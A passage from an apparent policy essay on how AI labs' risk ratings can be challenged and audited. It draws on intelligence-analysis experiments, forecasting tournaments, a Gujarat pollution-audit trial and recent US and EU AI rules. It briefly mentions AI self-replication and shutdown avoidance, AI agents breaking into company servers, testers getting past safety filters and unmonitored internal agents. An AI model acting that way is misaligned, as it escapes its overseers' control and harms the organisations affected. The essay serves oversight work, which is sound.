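| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final answer matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Match between their ratings of clues and the clues' real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

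ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not lead to better answers. The difference in average error between the groups could easily have been due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that ACH failed to help than that it made answers worse. Both groups did badly, given that someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points on average.

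Most of the trained analysts also didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 counted just the negative ratings, while 19 added up both positive and negative ones. Adding up both was arguably more sensible than what their course had taught them, but it means the experiment tested what people do after ACH training rather than ACH as Heuer designed it.

A defender of ACH could add that the task removed its main advantage. In real work, analysts often fail to think of the right explanation, but these analysts were given all four. They were also given exact percentages, and a five-point scale loses much of that detail. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This reply is fair about the scoring but less convincing about listing explanations, which matters more when a problem is messy. Testing the parts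 of ACH separately would help. Dhami, Belton and colleagues began to do this in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* by varying how the information was laid out for 161 people.

Reviewers have disagreed about what this evidence shows. In a 2017 review, Coulthart described ACH as effective, with "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, and they seem to be right, since the earlier experiments were small, some had poor control groups, and almost none measured accuracy. RAND found in 2016 that the US government still did not systematically evaluate techniques of this kind. It also found, in a small sample of intelligence papers, that those using the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Wider coverage is useful, but a paper can cover more outcomes and still misjudge which one is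 likely.

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more generally that many biases have an opposite, so a technique that pushes people away from one error can push them into the other. A procedure that makes overconfident people doubt themselves will make underconfident people's judgments worse. This could happen in practice. An analysis of 1,514 forecasts from one strategic intelligence unit found that they were very good and that the analysts had, if anything, been too cautious.

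They also argued that breaking a judgment into many small ones can add noise, or random variation in how people apply the same rule. In the tribes experiment, ACH required 48 separate ratings, and only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently. Mandel and Tetlock give a similar warning in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). A risk report with a long scoring table may therefore look more rigorous than a plain argument but be less reliable.

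Other methods can also reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagined how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence against their view. In another experiment, a single session with a training game reduced bias for at least two months. A reviewer could easily try the first method by asking the people who wrote a risk report what they would have written if a reassuring test had come out badly.

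### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Accuracy in the tribes experiment improved most when Mandel and colleagues corrected the analysts' answers arithmetically. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but most analysts' totals were far higher. The researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers by the smallest amount that made them total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so they would subtract five points from each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers cut it to 9.

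Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people, and after the third, adding one more made no significant difference. Part of the benefit did not depend on skill. Averaging random numbers reduced the errors by a similar amount, because extreme answers cancelled out. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some knowledge that the noise in their individual answers had obscured.

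*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence. Neither method made people more accurate, but correcting and averaging their probability estimates again improved accuracy greatly.

Labs could run into the same problem when they estimate risk. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when they estimate its parts separately. If Anthropic asked its staff for the probability of each of its eight pathways to catastrophe, the answers might add up to much more than their estimate for a catastrophe of any kind. Asking for both would expose the conflict. The tribes method wouldn't automatically fix it, because two pathways can happen together and the list may be incomplete.

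### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that people can learn to judge probabilities more accurately comes from forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which teams forecast, for example, whether a particular leader would lose power by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and outperformed the other teams.

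The tournament scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. People get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test which ones improved accuracy. Less than an hour of training in probability, including advice to start from how often similar events had happened before, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Working in a team also improved it. Team members shared information and questioned each other's reasoning, but each gave their own forecast.

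The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and moved the result further from 50%. The last step makes sense because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event is likely, each may say 70%, while someone with all ten pieces would be much more confident.

Dhami, Mandel, Mellers and Tetlock recommend in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* that intelligence agencies use similar methods and, wherever feasible, numerical probabilities. It is less certain how much better these methods are than ordinary intelligence analysis. Mandel (2019) doubted the claim that a prediction market for US intelligence staff had beaten traditional analysis, although he had himself urged agencies to try such methods.

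Most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year and were about kinds of events that had often happened before. Neither is true of questions about a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Forecasters and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried to apply these methods to AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. They included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. They worked in teams for several months and had incentives to write persuasive explanations. Few changed their minds, and at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

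In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptical group's, down from 250 times at the start.

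The participants disagreed sincerely, were well informed and had plenty of time, so these conditions aren't enough to produce agreement. The exercise was still useful because each side learned why the other disagreed. They also agreed more than expected about the distant future. The concerned group's median probability of severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so much of their dispute was about timing.

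The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Even a very informative test result may not settle a dispute between people who disagree about what would happen next.

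By 2025, some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament could be checked, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. But people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with how worried they were about extinction, so it couldn't be used to tell which side was right about that larger risk.

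### What carries over to a lab's risk rating

Most of the experiments on groups used students, and most of the tests on analysts used invented cases. This may matter less than it seems, because *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier experiments, finds no compelling evidence that bias works differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. A bigger difference is that students have no career or product at stake, while a lab's employee may have strong reasons not to agree with a critic even after seeing that the critic is right.

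The lack of feedback is the hardest problem. Suppose one reviewer thinks a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Ten years without such a catastrophe would raise the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2, because (0.999 ÷ 0.98)^10 ≈ 1.2. Someone who began by thinking both estimates equally likely should then give the lower one about 55%. Waiting is therefore a very slow way to find out who is right, and if the higher estimate is right, the catastrophe may happen in the meantime.

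More frequent events can tell reviewers apart much faster. Suppose two reviewers predict 20 independent events within a year. One gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each a 30% chance. If six of them happen, the second reviewer's view becomes about 22 times as credible relative to the first's. A lab could ask for predictions on matters such as these:

- whether outside testers will get past a new safety filter within 60 days
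- whether the next model will pass a test that the current one fails
- whether an audit will find internal AI agents running without monitoring

Scores on such questions would show who understands a lab's models and safeguards, so they would be useful evidence about many steps in a risk report. They wouldn't directly test whether a failure would lead to catastrophe. The lab would also have to record how it responded to each warning. Otherwise, if a reviewer predicts a failure and the lab prevents it by fixing the fault, a simple score would count the prediction as wrong even though the warning led to the fix.

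All of this requires stated probabilities. There is good evidence that they work for ordinary events, but much less evidence that people can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% one. A lab could therefore ask for the probability of each step in the argument, which is often high enough for people to judge. It should also ask for the overall probability directly, to catch any inflation in the estimate from splitting the risk into parts.

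Independent first judgments have some of the strongest evidence behind them and add almost no time or expense. Averaging people's judgments works best when they haven't copied each other's mistakes, and groups tend to choose whatever most members already preferred. Reviewers should therefore write down their own rating and reasons before they meet or learn the lab's rating. The lab could then compare these notes with the panel's final view to see whether anyone had dropped a serious objection.

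The case for sincere disagreement is good but narrower. It makes people share more information and think more widely, and it helps most when someone in the group is already close to the right answer. A lab can't know in advance who that is, so it has another reason to choose critics who disagree with it in different directions. If no sincere critic has the necessary clearance, an assigned one is still probably better than none. The lab should then check whether the assigned critic's arguments ever change a rating, because a longer discussion doesn't show that the arguments are working.

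## Who appoints, pays and empowers the challengers

Even without a bribe or a threat, a sincere and well-informed critic may soften a finding if the company under review decides whether to hire that critic again. Auditors who know they could lose next year's contract over a harsh report have a reason to settle doubtful points in the client's favour, and a client with several auditors to choose from will tend to pick a lenient one.

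As METR has acknowledged, an evaluator who takes no fee can feel similar pressure, because a lab can also withdraw access. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries partly relieve this pressure with mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators. Nobody has measured how much the pressure changes what AI evaluators write. But there is very good evidence from factories in India on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

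### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who sends the report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed false reports.

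*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audits were cheap and unreliable in practice. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Presumably, some auditors were reporting measurements they had never taken.

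Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the plants at random and ran the new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a small profit.
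- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

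| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

If all the auditors' errors favoured the factories, a passing result had about a 66% chance of being correct under the old system and about a 92% chance under the new one.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants at 75–100% of the limit, while the back-checks put only 19% there. A reading in that range lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. The new system reduced this kind of cheating but did not end it, since 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

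Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarged this difference, and capping the highest readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

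The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the factory expected a serious penalty.

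The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. The parts probably also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee and still invent their readings. If factories still chose the auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

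Conflicts of interest affect auditors in rich countries too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

Most outside reviews of AI labs resemble the old Gujarat system, in that the lab chooses the reviewer and negotiates the terms. But a risk report is harder to back-check than a chimney's emissions. In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same pollutant at the same place with the same equipment. At an AI lab, a second evaluator could rerun a hacking test, reread a random sample of transcripts or confirm that a filter was running, but nobody can check a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "low" by measuring it again.

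Paying auditors for accuracy on that last question would mean paying them to agree with the second evaluator, and both might then give the conventional answer. It would be safer to base their pay on facts that someone can check, and not on their overall judgment.

Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, whereas only a handful of organisations can do a deep review of a frontier lab. But even a draw among three would stop a lab from always choosing the friendliest. The draw needn't happen every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, as an AI auditor would. A lab could have the same auditor for several years, as long as it couldn't dismiss the auditor early or decide whether to renew the assignment.

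The choice of challengers can be biased even when the lab doesn't make it. Critics of the CIA's estimates helped choose the members of Team B, which predictably agreed with them. A regulator or charity that wanted AI development to slow down, or to speed up, could likewise choose auditors who shared its view. Choosing at random from qualified candidates limits this problem better than using a selection committee, though somebody still has to decide who is qualified.

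### Who else could pay

AI evaluators currently get most of their money from philanthropy and the labs. Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources, as well as mixtures of them. Each has some attraction and a likely weakness:

| Who pays | Attraction | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | A policy has a maximum payout, and the insurer does not pay for damage beyond it |
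| A fund run by a regulator | The lab cannot reward a kind report | Auditors may want to please the regulator |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | A faulty model could harm them directly | Each would prefer the others to pay |
| A levy on the industry | Even a small one could pay for many more audits | The labs may control the body that spends it |

Brundage and colleagues are most interested in insurers and regulators as payers, because they have more reason to want an accurate answer. This is plausible for ordinary accidents but less convincing for catastrophes. If an insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has much less reason to investigate the risk of a rare disaster than that of frequent small failures.

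A regulator's fund is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The lab could still pay for its audit through a fixed charge, but the regulator would choose the auditor and set the fee. The regulator would need the legal power to collect the charge and enough independence to resist political pressure over its choices.

Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any one model for appointing and paying auditors because so little research has compared the options. They wrote in January 2026 that they wanted progress by the end of the year on alternatives to companies choosing and paying their auditors, before the AI auditing business grew much larger. Six companies are nonetheless due to hire their own auditors by then.

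### Could independence rules leave nobody qualified?

Auditors can have conflicts of interest besides payment. They may own shares in the lab, hope to work there or have helped to build the system under review. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company. They also want audit firms to keep audits separate from consulting, disclose their ties to labs and observe waiting periods when staff move between audit firms and labs.

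The main objection to such rules is that there are very few experts. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. If the rules excluded all of them, a lab might get an auditor who was independent but didn't know enough to find the lab's mistakes.

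Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client could also be hard to meet. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each client, which is above both limits. It could meet them by taking on other work, or regulators could set a higher limit for frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues suggest might be necessary.

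They propose applying the strictest rules to the lead auditor and looser ones to specialists. For example, a recent employee could serve as a subcontractor with the narrow task of explaining how a lab's training system works. Everyone involved would have to disclose their shares. The obvious way to cheat would be to appoint a lead auditor without conflicts of interest as a front while a conflicted subcontractor did most of the work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings should discourage this, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

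This seems a sensible compromise if the specialists stick to technical questions. A former employee can point out that a test omitted an important training run without deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But exceptions should expire, because labs can usually pay more than evaluators and could make experts scarcer by hiring them, then argue that the shortage justifies weaker rules.

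Someone also needs to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It could inspect audits and revoke bad auditors' credentials. It could also arrange back-checks, since no other organization is an obvious choice to do so.

### What the state laws and the EU Code require

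Paying auditors independently does not help if the lab refuses them access. Three American states and the European Union have rules relevant to access. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, to which Illinois has added independent audits.

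The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it | No audit requirement | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent evaluations, if the developer can find qualified evaluators |
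| What reviewers may see | Whatever the developer offers | Whatever the developer offers | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | The model, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| What officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | A redacted audit report; incident reports within 72 hours | The developer's safety reports |
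| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same core template as California | Same core template; the developer must keep the full audit | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff who go to officials or managers | Lacks the internal duties that Illinois added | Adds internal reporting duties | Bars retaliation for reporting risks to the authorities |

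**Outside review.** A large developer in California must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part. It could probably meet both duties by saying that it used no outside evaluators. The law makes early testing a little easier, because giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it and so doesn't trigger the release paperwork. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the text of SB 315, has a similar exemption.

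Illinois goes much further, with what the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first law in the United States to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The audit is useful, but like the yearly procedural check in Anthropic's policy, it can leave the developer's conclusions about risk unexamined.

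The EU Code comes closer to requiring tests of the danger itself, and it extends outside evaluation to models already on the market. But it makes an exception for developers who can't find qualified evaluators, so the shortage of experts lets them avoid outside evaluation. Regulators could limit this by asking a developer which evaluators it approached, what terms it offered and why the evaluators refused. If every evaluator turned down a contract that gave them four days and no right to publish, the developer shouldn't be able to claim that nobody was available.

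**Access and redaction.** The Illinois auditor must receive all necessary materials, have suitable experience and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted version. The state can therefore order an audit without being able to read all of it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, so a court might still be able to demand it.

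In California, developers must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not redact something because it is embarrassing, but "trade secrets" can cover a great deal, and the law doesn't appoint anyone to compare the redacted and full versions. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection against selective redaction, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

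Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on incidents, so residents may learn how many happened but not which company was responsible.

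California's whistleblower protections are strong for the people they cover. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report on the investigation every month, and normally share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment temporarily must consider whether it would deter other employees from reporting.

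However, these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed a fault in the training code might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The rules protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. An employee in the position of OpenAI's dismissed contact for METR could not count on them to protect conversations with METR, even about a serious danger.

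California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest labs. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could cut off a factory's electricity. Bad publicity may worry a lab more than these fines do, which makes the redactions more important.

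There is no comparable federal law. DLA Piper lists a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as one sign of interest in independent audits elsewhere. A federal incident investigator with subpoena power also remains a proposal.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. It set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies:

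| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when the company will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect inside the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to hold a compliance review by an independent board committee |

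The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post. This is a reasonable priority after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies' servers.

The commitment on auditors is much vaguer. "Monitor model safety" could mean running a few tests on a released product, or reading internal incident reports and interviewing staff. The announcement does not say what the auditor may see, whether unreleased models count, who will read the findings, or whether the auditor may publicly disagree with the company. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and start the audit in summer. The companies could remove some of this uncertainty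 by stating which AI Assurance Level they are aiming for.

The companies will also choose their auditors, and the announcement does not require anyone else to pay them. Gujarat's auditors worked under the same arrangement when they passed so many polluting factories. AI auditors may be more honest, particularly if they are non-profits with a reputation to protect, but nobody has arranged back-checks to test whether they are.

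Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The dates still give journalists and legislators something definite to ask about in January. The deadlines also apply to companies that have done less outside testing than Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues described Meta's record, for example, as variable.

A government task force oversees the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office also oversees the intelligence agencies' rules on challenging their own judgments. Those rules apply to intelligence analysts and don't bind the task force or the labs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers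 on Science and Technology to assess AI risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability".

That report could define what an auditor should examine and how much access is enough. But if the 120 days began with the charter, they end on 12 February 2027, six weeks after the companies are due to hire their auditors. Contracts signed in December should allow for changes in scope, or the first audits may follow whatever terms the companies preferred.

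### When the government's review is secret

The government also reviews some models itself. An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The government can get access to these models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should be "developed through democratic institutions" to promote accountability and public trust.

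*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not release information about this framework. Outsiders therefore can't check which dangers the government tests for, what result would worry it, or how it treats a company that objects.

There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. Government testers with clearances can read a lab's most sensitive evidence, which avoids creating a new group of private reviewers who might leak it. Their test questions also need as much protection as any other evaluator's.

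But a reviewer can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. People who can't see a lab's evidence need some reason to trust the reviewer who can. If they don't know the reviewer's standards, they learn very little from a statement that the government found a model acceptable. The model may have passed a demanding test, or officials may have wanted it on the market quickly to keep ahead of China. A decision to delay a model is equally hard to interpret.

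Within days of the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on strong evidence in June, or whether the models had become any safer by July.

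Federal secrecy could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a confidential testing agreement could, in principle, limit what a developer tells California.

The government could publish its criteria, its testers' qualifications, how long they had and how many models they rejected, while keeping the questions and detailed results secret. Brundage and colleagues credit Britain's AI Security Institute with publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, so some openness is possible. A congressional committee with cleared staff could then read the full files and report whether officials had followed their own criteria. The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the Team B exercise in this way, but its report came out more than a year after the exercise ended. A committee checking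 AI reviews would have to work much faster, since a model can have millions of users within days of its release.
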